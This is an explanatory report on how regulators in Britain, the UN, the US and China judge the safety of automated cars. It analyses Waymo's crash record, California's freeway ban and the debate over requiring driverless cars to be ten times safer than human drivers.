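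Under the tenth, anyone who compares a car with human drivers should use unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding British drivers in similar places and circumstances. A company could not rely on comparing its cars on quiet American suburban streets with all drivers in London, including drunk ones. This is the closest the draft comes to defining the human benchmark, but it does not explain how to find the crash rate of such drivers. Police reports describe the people who crashed, but researchers also need to know how many miles sober and attentive people drive to calculate a rate.

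The statement does not cover the moment when a car hands control back to a person, which other parts of the British rules will address. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. Depending on the outcome, ministers plan to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

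### The public workshops

Before drafting the principles, the government commissioned six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and around Acle in Norfolk. Each place had one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports moderate support for the benchmark but many complaints about its wording. One participant called it "quite woolly". Others wanted to add "considerate" or to tie the standard to the advanced driving test.

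Most of the participants who drove thought the majority of British motorists were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. Someone who thinks nearly everyone drives well will take "careful and competent" to describe ordinary driving, and several participants did take it to mean average.

Participants accepted the benchmark only once it was clear that it was stricter than the standard of an average driver. Some wanted a higher standard still, including non-drivers in Norfolk, who drew comparisons with other professions, such as surgery, and thought that automated systems should do better than people instead of copying them. A non-driver in Leicester thought instead that society forgives human drivers some mistakes and should do the same for automated cars.

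The support may not carry over to the legal standard, because the researchers described something stricter. They used a graph that presented careful and competent driving as a "golden standard", and their recommendations equate it with "only the standard of the very best drivers". The government's explanation is less demanding, taking the average driver and leaving out those who are careless, impaired or distracted. If nine in ten drivers are careful on a normal day, a car could match them without driving nearly as well as the very best. The researchers also acknowledged that the workshops were too small to represent the country.

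Participants most trusted independent certification and real-world safety results, and distrusted information from manufacturers. That is awkward for the UN rules, which rely heavily on manufacturers' evidence, although regulators and auditors check it.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, governments at the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two nearly identical texts on automated driving systems, because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, as in Britain and the EU. The parallel *global technical regulation* also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both apply from Level 3 upwards, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

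The global regulation passed by consensus, with China, the EU, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among those in favour, according to session reports in *ADS* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the legal process for Regulation 185 is longer. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's member countries object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

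Regulation 185 requires, "as a general concept", at least the safety of a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must also show that the system is free from *unreasonable risk*. The regulation quantifies neither standard. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, notes that it sets no quantitative performance requirements and prescribes no particular technology. It does contain plain-language duties. For example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system must aim to make any unavoidable collision less severe.

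The manufacturer has to turn these general duties into a safety case. It first describes the operational design domain, then identifies the hazards there and argues that its car handles them. For example, a company that wants to run cars in a city at night might claim that they will stop for a pedestrian in dark clothing. It could argue that the sensors detect such a person at 60 metres and that the car needs 25 metres to stop from 50 km/h. The evidence would come from simulations, track tests and public roads. The authority could then question how the simulations handle rain and demand a demonstration.

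The manufacturer must also run a *safety management system*, the procedures and responsibilities that control safety risks from design to retirement. The system must have regular internal and external audits. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor the cars, investigate dangerous events and report them to the authorities. Each car must record safety-related data. If the cars in the example began to fail to detect pedestrians on wet nights, the company would have to report the problem and revise its safety case.

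This approach lets regulators assess hazards that a fixed test would miss. But it demands more of them, because they have to find the weak step in an argument written by people who know the system far better. At a meeting in October 2026, British officials listed requirements in Regulation 185 that had no matching provision for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. Japan pointed out at the same meeting that some companies now use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions, and that an investigator may be unable to find out why it made a mistake.

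### Turning a careful driver into a calculation

The older UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping on motorways, shows that a regulator can define careful driving in numbers. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a study from the European Commission's research centre, explains that the regulation uses two driver models to identify preventable crashes in three kinds of motorway event. If the model driver would avoid a crash, the automated car must avoid it too.

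One of these events is a *cut-in*, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead. In the simpler model, the danger begins when the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane and less than two seconds from a collision. The model driver, who brakes but does not swerve, takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, which slows the car by about 27 km/h every second.

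Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car doing 40 km/h cuts in. The gap between them shrinks by 5.6 metres every second until the automated car slows down. For the model driver, it would shrink like this:

| Stage | Duration | Gap lost |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the risk | 0.4 s | 2.2 m |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 2.9 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.4 s | 0.7 m |
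| Total | 2.2 s | 10.0 m |

(This leaves out the slightly harder braking that the model allows once the other car is directly ahead.) If the gap is 11 metres when the danger begins, the model driver avoids the crash with a metre to spare, so the automated car must avoid it as well. If the gap is 8 metres, the model driver hits the other car while going about 18 km/h faster than it. The regulation treats that crash as unpreventable, and the automated car only has to reduce the harm.

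The result depends heavily on the reaction time. A model driver who started braking a quarter of a second sooner would need only 8.6 metres. A machine that started braking after half a second would need 6.4 metres, so it could prevent many crashes that the regulation excuses. The human delay makes the standard easy to test, but it also allows a machine to react as slowly as the model driver.

The second model reacts earlier, braking gently when a situation starts to look risky. This is closer to what people usually mean by careful driving. A good driver who sees a car drifting towards their lane eases off before there is an emergency, and may never need to brake at the full 0.774 g.

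Regulation 157 also sets some numbers directly. In the 2021 text, as Lexploria reproduces it, a car at 60 km/h must normally keep at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front. For situations without a specific rule, the standard is what a competent and careful human driver could do.

Regulation 185 covers more than motorway lanes, and nobody has written a comparable model for a driver who meets a cyclist, a bin lorry and a pedestrian at a junction. Draft guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would therefore let manufacturers choose the method. They could compare their car with a reference driver, as in the calculation above, or assess its behaviour against a list of what good drivers do. They would have to explain their choice, but neither approach would be presumed better.

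### The United States and China

The United States voted for the global regulation but does not have to copy it into national law, and Sidley's lawyers think it almost certainly won't. One obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and a duty to match a careful driver is neither unless someone turns it into tests.

The American regulator, NHTSA, has begun to consider what such tests might cover. In July 2026 it invited comments on new guidance that may include a chapter on *behavioral competencies*, or what an automated car should be able to do, such as merging into traffic or giving way to a fire engine. The comment period runs until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A list of competencies would resemble the British principles, but the guidance would be voluntary, so no American company would have to satisfy it before putting a car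 on the road. Congress could change this with the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February that would clarify and expand NHTSA's powers over automated vehicles and replace state rules with a federal framework.

China is moving faster towards binding rules. Its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, came out on 30 July 2026. It applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the fallback user of a Level 3 car does not take over, the car must bring itself to a safer state and be able to change lanes to do so. A car that can reach the hard shoulder is less likely to stop in fast traffic, one of the weaknesses of Level 3 discussed in the previous section.

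Chinese officials based their standard on the draft global regulation but added more detailed provisions, their delegate explained in a session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Detailed provisions are easier for an inspector to check, but they also make it easier for a manufacturer to design for the test, and they may not suit the next generation of systems.

### Is the standard too vague, too low or impossible to measure?

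The complaint about vagueness is partly right. Two competent engineers can disagree about what a careful driver would do, and the cut-in example shows that a quarter-second difference in the driver model changes whether some crashes count as preventable. But courts and driving examiners already apply similar standards to people. The British driving-test agency has worked with the vehicle approval agency to adapt its examiners' framework to automated cars. In the Netherlands, RDW is considering an even more precise benchmark for lane-keeping systems: a driver good enough to enter the national training programme for driving examiners. Regulators can make the standard clear enough to use, but they have not agreed on one version, and manufacturers have an incentive to favour the most lenient one.

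Careful drivers are safer than average, as defenders of the standard say when critics call it too low, but nobody knows by how much. The comparison also leaves out what a machine could do. A careful person needs about a second to react and can look in only one direction at a time. If an automated car reacts faster and sees all around, requiring it only to match the person wastes some of its ability. Regulators could keep the careful driver as the minimum and also expect a car to avoid crashes that the best systems on the market already avoid. The requirement would then rise as the technology improved, and nobody would have to define a superhuman driver in advance. This approach would cost smaller companies more, however, and might leave fewer of them to compete.

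The complaint about measurement is harder to answer. The British government believes that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. An examiner can infer from a test how a person will drive elsewhere because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who stops for ten pedestrians will recognise an eleventh who is pushing a bicycle. Uber's test car in Tempe detected such a pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her. A machine can pass a driving test and still have a weakness that no examiner would think to look for, and every car that runs the same software may share it.

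Regulators therefore need evidence from the road as well as tests of behaviour, and they need it before many people are hurt. Near misses may provide some. The European Commission has tested possible warning signs on American recordings of human driving that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, with a score of 0.883, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But fewer close approaches by automated cars might not mean proportionately fewer injuries, because these cars may crash for different reasons than human drivers do.

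Britain could deal with much of this without changing the Act. The principles can still describe behaviour at authorisation, when crash data are scarce. For the yearly report, ministers could publish the crash rate they attribute to careful and competent drivers on each type of road, and the crash rate that would lead them to restrict or suspend a fleet. Developers would then know what their cars had to achieve, and the public could see what ministers meant by "equivalent".

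## Waymo's safety record and California's freeway ban

Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs Level 4 robotaxis in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. British ministers cited its crash figures as a sign that automated cars can be safer than average drivers. But in November 2026, California called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from its freeways.

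### The record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places, a reduction of 82.12%. By those figures, Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles, and average drivers would have been in about 1,024, or 3.77 per million miles.

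| Type of crash | Expected from average drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

These counts include crashes that other drivers caused. Nearly half of Waymo's 183 injury crashes were rear-end collisions. The biggest reduction was at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404.

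Luck cannot explain differences this large. Random variation might move a count of 183 up or down by about 27, which would hardly change the comparison with 1,024. The three crashes with serious injury or death are a much smaller sample, but even nine would have been 84% fewer than expected. Pedestrians and cyclists also benefited at least as much as people in general.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

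The result depends on an estimate of 1,024 crashes that never happened, which Waymo calculates from police crash records and traffic mileage for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and the kinds of road its cars use, leaving out freeways. Because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, it then weights each part in the human figures by that part's share of Waymo's own mileage.

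Next, Waymo corrects for crashes that people do not report to the police. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo counts every 68 in the police records as 100. Robotaxi companies, by contrast, have to report every crash in which anyone claims an injury.

Waymo also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each driver has had one crash per 100 miles. Since Waymo counts every crash that involves one of its cars, the second rate is the fair comparison. The average American crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo with the first rate would make it look almost twice as bad as it is.

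Some of these choices favour Waymo, but none accounts for its lower injury crash rate. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. San Francisco affects the result most, because its high benchmark of 6.71 crashes per million miles accounts for about 553 of the 1,024 crashes expected of human drivers. If that benchmark were a third too high, Waymo would still have 79% fewer injury crashes overall.

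The margin is also wide enough that any traffic added by cheap rides should not raise the total number of crashes. At these rates, Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased.

A more serious limitation is that Waymo compares its cars with average drivers instead of careful ones. Waymo says it does this to measure its cars' effect on traffic as it is. For a stricter comparison, it uses a simulated driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger. This driver is closer to Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo's engineers reconstruct a real crash on a computer, put the simulated driver in the place of one of the people involved, and check whether that driver would have avoided the crash. Then they do the same with their own software.

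In 2022, Waymo's researchers compared its software with a simulated attentive driver in 16 dangerous situations from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which someone else had made the first mistake. The attentive driver avoided 10 of the 16 collisions and Waymo's software avoided 12. That is a far smaller advantage than 82%, and it comes from a very small sample that Waymo simulated itself. As with Britain's benchmark, nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers on real roads. Waymo has shown that its cars are much safer than average drivers on city streets, but not how much safer they are than careful ones.

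### What the insurers found

The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims, which avoids the problem of unreported crashes. Musselwhite (2024), in *Waymo shows 90% fewer claims than advanced human-driven vehicles*, reported that over 25.3 million miles Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Waymo had nine property damage claims, while human drivers would have had about 75.

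Liability claims also reflect fault better than crash counts do, because an insurer usually pays only when its customer was at fault. When Swiss Re compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo's advantage shrank only to 86% for property damage claims and 90% for injury claims. This largely answers Koopman and Widen's worry that a driverless fleet might look safe just because its cars are new.

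The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety provided a more independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed 736 reports of crashes that automated cars had on public roads between 2021 and 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard. Of these, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the reduction Waymo itself reported, though the researchers did not correct for unreported human crashes.

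Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been about half the human rate, so the figure doesn't show whether Waymo was safer than human drivers there.

The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss because it is based on 25 crashes in 16 million miles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the smaller gain there might come from people reporting crashes to the police inconsistently. Geography probably contributed too, since Waymo drove mainly in the city itself, while the human figures also covered Oakland and other surrounding areas.

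Teoh and colleagues also note that 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos were empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no safer. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and in Waymo's data the reduction is 82% both for crashes in which airbags inflated and for crashes with injuries. Empty cars can therefore explain only a small part of the difference.

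Waymo's good results do not extend to driverless cars in general. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types, reports that Waymo already had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 7.1 million miles, which supports the view that its advantage has lasted as its service has grown. Its former competitor Cruise did much worse. According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), people driving for Uber in San Francisco had 15.5 crashes per million miles, Waymo had 14.1 in its early driverless tests, and Cruise had about 60. Waymo and Cruise both had to report tiny bumps that an Uber driver might not mention, so that requirement does not explain the gap between them.

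Regulators cannot make the same comparison for most of Waymo's competitors today, because American companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. A simple remedy would be to make monthly mileage reports a condition of every permit.

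### How many miles would prove that the cars kill fewer people

Deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles reveal little about them. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out the necessary distance in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If a car causes deaths at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, a company must drive so far that a car with that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a death:

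e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *r*, or about 3 ÷ *r*

Kalra and Paddock used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that a company would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars are as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are ten times as safe would take 2.75 billion miles, also without a death.

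By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven nearly 275 million miles, and its cars had been involved in two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles stopped at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in one of the other vehicles. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed him. Neither crash suggests that Waymo's software drove badly, but a fair comparison has to count both deaths because the human death rate also includes people killed by someone else's mistake. With two deaths, the distance needed to show parity with human drivers rises to about 578 million miles.

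The insurance institute's data allow a rough comparison that suits city streets better. Human drivers in the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo was in only two, average drivers would have two or fewer by chance about one time in 16. Waymo's count of three crashes with serious injury or death leaves room for a third fatal crash, and average drivers would have three or fewer about one time in seven. Both results suggest fewer deaths with Waymo, but neither reaches the usual standard of 95% confidence. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately.

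Software changes make it even harder to prove that the cars are safe. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the cars may now differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. If the mileage count restarted with every major update, no company would ever drive enough miles to prove its cars safe.

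Regulators therefore have to infer the risk of death from less severe crashes. This is reasonable up to a point, since speeding, drunk driving and distraction cause both fatal and less severe crashes, and replacing the human driver with software eliminates drunk driving and phone use at the wheel. The inference is weakest for errors that human drivers rarely make. For example, a car might drive into a group of road workers and kill several of them, and millions of miles of safe driving at junctions would not show how likely such a crash is.

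### What the remote assistants do

When Waymo's software cannot interpret a situation, it sends a question to a remote assistant. The assistant looks at the view from the car's cameras, then answers the question or suggests a route. The software keeps control of the steering and brakes throughout and can reject the suggestion.

In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Each assistant covers more than 40 cars on average, so they cannot watch the road as a safety operator does. They are not fallback users either, because the car must handle emergencies on its own.

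Reimer objects to calling this arrangement autonomous because of the "human components behind the scenes". He is wrong by SAE International's definitions, since the software does all the driving, but his objection does apply to the crash figures, which describe the cars and their assistants together. A company that copied the software but hired fewer or worse assistants might not get the same results. California has started to regulate remote staff as well, setting new standards for them in rules adopted in April 2026, according to Sierra Daily News.

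Remote assistance has two weaknesses. The software requests help only when it detects a problem, so it will not request help if it mistakes a closed lane for an open one. The assistant can also be wrong, as happened with a school bus.

### The school buses

American drivers traveling in either direction must usually stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, someone filmed a Waymo in Atlanta driving around a bus that was letting children off, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. In Austin, the school district's bus cameras had recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo's cars by early December. Waymo had updated its software in November, but the district counted at least five violations after that. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off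 children. Waymo refused. It recalled about 3,000 cars to record the software change with the regulator.

The violations continued, and in January 2026 the NTSB, which had investigated the Tempe crash, began its own inquiry. In one case it examined, the car had stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. In this case, human involvement made the system less safe than it would have been if the software had kept the car waiting.

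None of these cars hit a child. Human drivers in Austin also pass school buses illegally thousands of times a year, so Waymo's rate per mile might not be worse than theirs. But the district said that about 98% of the people it fined once were never caught again. A fine changes how one person drives, while Waymo's cars all run much the same software. A mistake by one car therefore suggests that the others could make it too, and a failed repair leaves the fault in all of them.

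### The freeway order

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, imposed restrictions, and Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country. In June it filed a recall report that described more than a dozen such incursions, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

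The recall covered nearly 4,000 vehicles. Waymo changed the software to improve how it recognises construction scenes and chooses routes, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). Waymo gradually resumed freeway trips from late July.

The repair did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. A video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

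On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The order became public six days later. A DMV spokesman told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026) that the main reason was that Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered active work zones despite the earlier restrictions and repairs.

Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that its cars hit nothing (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to accept after more than a dozen incursions before the recall and three more on one day after it. The lack of injuries is also weak evidence that the cars were safe. Even if each incursion had a one-in-three chance of hurting someone, three in a row would cause no injuries about 30% of the time.

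The order applies only in California, but Waymo also suspended its driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and it provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. The DMV has set no date for lifting the California ban, which will last until Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

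### Whether to restrict a car that is safer on average

Waymo's supporters can argue that the ban causes more injuries than it prevents. Suppose that without the ban, driverless cars would have driven ten million freeway miles and had five ordinary injury crashes, while human drivers would have had ten over the same distance. If the cars also entered 20 construction zones and hurt someone in one case out of ten, that would add two, for a total of seven. If all the passengers rode with human drivers instead, there would be three more injury crashes. The ban would reduce injuries only if more than a quarter of the construction-zone entries hurt someone. Injuries in human-driven cars are also easy to overlook, because nobody publicizes the crashes that a robotaxi would have avoided.

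Demanding perfection can also be dangerous. Reimer told Sataua that people expect robotaxis to work perfectly, and that they shouldn't. If regulators stopped a fleet after every visible mistake, they would hold it to a standard that no human driver meets, and companies might learn to hide their mistakes. Cruise failed to give NHTSA a full report of a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

The argument for the DMV starts from the fact that every figure in Waymo's favour comes from city streets. Waymo excludes freeways from its benchmark because it has driven too few miles on them, and its cars did not drive there without a driver during the period the insurance institute studied. The five crashes in the example above are therefore invented, and nobody outside Waymo can replace them with a real number. A permit covers particular roads and conditions, and a good record on one kind of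 road does not show that a car is safe on another.

The people at risk are also different. A road worker gets nothing from a passenger's faster trip to the airport and is protected only by cones and signs, which don't work if drivers ignore them. Regulators already act against specific defects in products that are safe on average. If a car's airbags can explode, its maker must replace them, even if people in that model die less often than people in other cars.

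The DMV has the better case, mainly because its order is narrow and followed a failed repair. It let Waymo's cars stay on streets, where the evidence for their safety is strong, and removed them from freeways, where the evidence is limited and a known fault had recurred. A ban on the whole fleet would have been much harder to defend, because it would have returned half a million rides a week to human drivers, who have several times as many injury crashes.

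The DMV has not said publicly how much proof it wants, which weakens the order. It could use Kalra and Paddock's formula, by which Waymo would need to drive past about 3,000 closures without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo's specialists could record these passes on the freeway tests already under way, counting every intervention as a failure. The closures would have to vary in layout, lighting and weather, because 3,000 trips past the same one would prove very little.

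## The proposal that driverless cars be ten times safer, and the case for a lower bar

California has not said how safe Waymo's cars must become before they can return to its freeways. Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded in 2014 by people whose relatives had been killed or badly hurt in crashes, has proposed a standard for all roads. In June 2026 it called for driverless cars to be ten times as safe as human drivers before companies can run them at full commercial scale. Researchers at RAND had argued in 2017 that waiting for cars that safe could lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths.

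### The Gain and Guard rule

In *Safety First, Always* (2026), Families for Safe Streets combines two conditions in what it calls the Gain and Guard rule:

- *Gain*: the cars' rates of deaths, injuries and crashes must be at most a tenth of the human rates. This is an average over all the operational design domains where regulators allow the cars, and the domains where they drive most count most.
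- *Guard*: those rates must not exceed the human rates in any single domain.

Suppose a company's driverless cars have 15 injury crashes in dry weather and 12 on rainy nights, while human drivers would have 290 and 10 over the same distance. The cars' total of 27 is less than a tenth of the human total of 300, so they pass Gain, but they fail Guard because they crash more often than people do on rainy nights. Without Guard, the company's good overall record could hide that weakness.

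Under the framework, cars that are not yet ten times as safe as human drivers could still run in supervised pilots. It has five stages, from simulation to full commercial service, and regulators decide when a company moves up. Its example thresholds for the pilots are two and four times as safe as human drivers, according to *Ten Times Safer*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes by Andrew Miller, who advised on the framework and endorses it. San Francisco's county transport authority has proposed similar stages in its *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, which would also let regulators send a company back to an earlier stage.

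Marco Conner of Families for Safe Streets describes the tenfold standard as a minimum that should eventually rise to a hundred times. Conner (2026), in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, and Miller both cite Waymo as evidence that companies can meet the tenfold standard. Waymo's own figures support this only for some kinds of crash. Its cars were about 19 times as safe as average drivers for crashes with serious injury or death, but only 5.6 times as safe for injury crashes in general, and its cars have driven too few miles to show a tenfold reduction in deaths alone.

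Part of the difficulty, as Goodall (2021) points out in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, is that even a perfect driver gets hit by other people. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions. A regulator could count only crashes that were the car's fault, but Koopman and Widen warn that this would excuse a fleet that brakes for no visible reason and gets rear-ended twice as often as human drivers. They want automated cars to have lower rates of both at-fault crashes and total crashes than human drivers.

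If regulators applied the Gain condition literally, they would keep Waymo in the pilot stages for missing the target. Any passengers who then switched to human drivers would be in several times as many injury crashes per mile.

### Why "never worse" is hard to measure

A car that passes Gain can fail Guard only in a domain where human drivers would have had less than a tenth of all crashes. If the domain had a larger share, doing worse than human drivers there would be enough to put the car's total over Gain's limit, so Guard matters most in the domains with the least data.

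Deaths are too rare to show whether a car is ten times as safe as human drivers in each domain. Suppose regulators divide a company's driving into 40 domains, such as rainy nights, and its cars drive 10 million miles in each. At about one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause an average of 0.1 deaths per domain. A car that was ten times as safe everywhere would cause an average of 0.01 per domain, or 0.4 in all, so there would be a 33% chance of at least one death. A single death would put its domain at ten times the human rate. A regulator who failed the car for that death would reject a car that met the standard everywhere, but one who dismissed single deaths as bad luck might pass a car that was dangerous on rainy nights.

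Miller would fix Guard by judging each domain on events that happen more often, such as injuries, crashes, insurance claims and illegal driving. At the human rate in Waymo's cities, 10 million miles would produce about 38 injury crashes, enough to notice if driverless cars had half or twice as many. Families for Safe Streets has already proposed rules for illegal driving, called the Lawful AV. Under these rules, a company whose cars kept breaking traffic law would face a review, then suspension, then the loss of its permit, even if nobody was hurt. Miller also wants states to agree in advance on a list of domains and how much data each needs before its results count.

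California's freeway order already resembles this repair, because the state acted on how often Waymo's cars entered work zones without waiting for injuries. But much depends on how broadly regulators define each domain. Treating all freeway driving as one domain can hide a weakness in work zones, while giving every hazard its own domain would leave most of them with too little data to estimate even injury rates.

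Guard also protects people in each domain, but not each group of people. It would permit the extra pedestrian deaths in the first section's invented city if the whole city counted as one domain. Families for Safe Streets partly addresses this by separately requiring cars to detect people equally well whatever their age, body type, skin tone or mobility device. Regulators can test that on a track before anyone gets hurt, but the test would not catch a car that detects every pedestrian but drives too close to them.

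### RAND's case for early release

Nidhi Kalra had calculated how many miles of driving would prove a car safe. She and David Groves then studied the harm caused by delaying automated cars. Their RAND report *The Enemy of Good* (2017) compares three policies, which release the cars to consumers when they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. A car that is 90% safer has a tenth of the crashes, so the strictest policy sets the same bar as Gain.

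Their model calculates yearly road deaths with and without automated cars from assumptions that the user supplies. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list these inputs:

- how much people would drive without automated cars, and how quickly ordinary cars become safer;
- when automated cars arrive, how fast they spread, and whether they lead people to travel more;
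- how safe they are at first and later, and whether cars already on the road can receive the improvements.

Kalra and Groves tried 500 combinations of assumptions about these things rather than predicting them. Over 15 years, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all the combinations, according to the passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017). The gain was thousands of lives, and under some assumptions hundreds of thousands. Over 30 years, the 10% policy did better in every combination, often by more than half a million lives.

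RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two possible futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of American driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. People trust these cars sooner, so they account for 80% of driving after 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070.

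The result depends mainly on the assumption that cars improve by driving many miles among the public. Kalra and Groves found that if cars could improve as quickly in small test fleets, waiting might lead to about as many deaths as early release, but they thought such rapid improvement implausible.

Waymo's record suggests that it was more plausible than they thought. After only 7.1 million miles without a driver, its cars already had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Americans drive 3.3 trillion miles a year, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, so they cover 7.1 million miles in about 70 seconds. Waymo had tested its cars for years beforehand, but it did not need to sell mediocre cars to millions of people. After another 264 million miles, the reduction had risen only to 82%, though the service had also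 expanded to new places. Waymo's former competitor Cruise shows that small fleets do not guarantee good results either.

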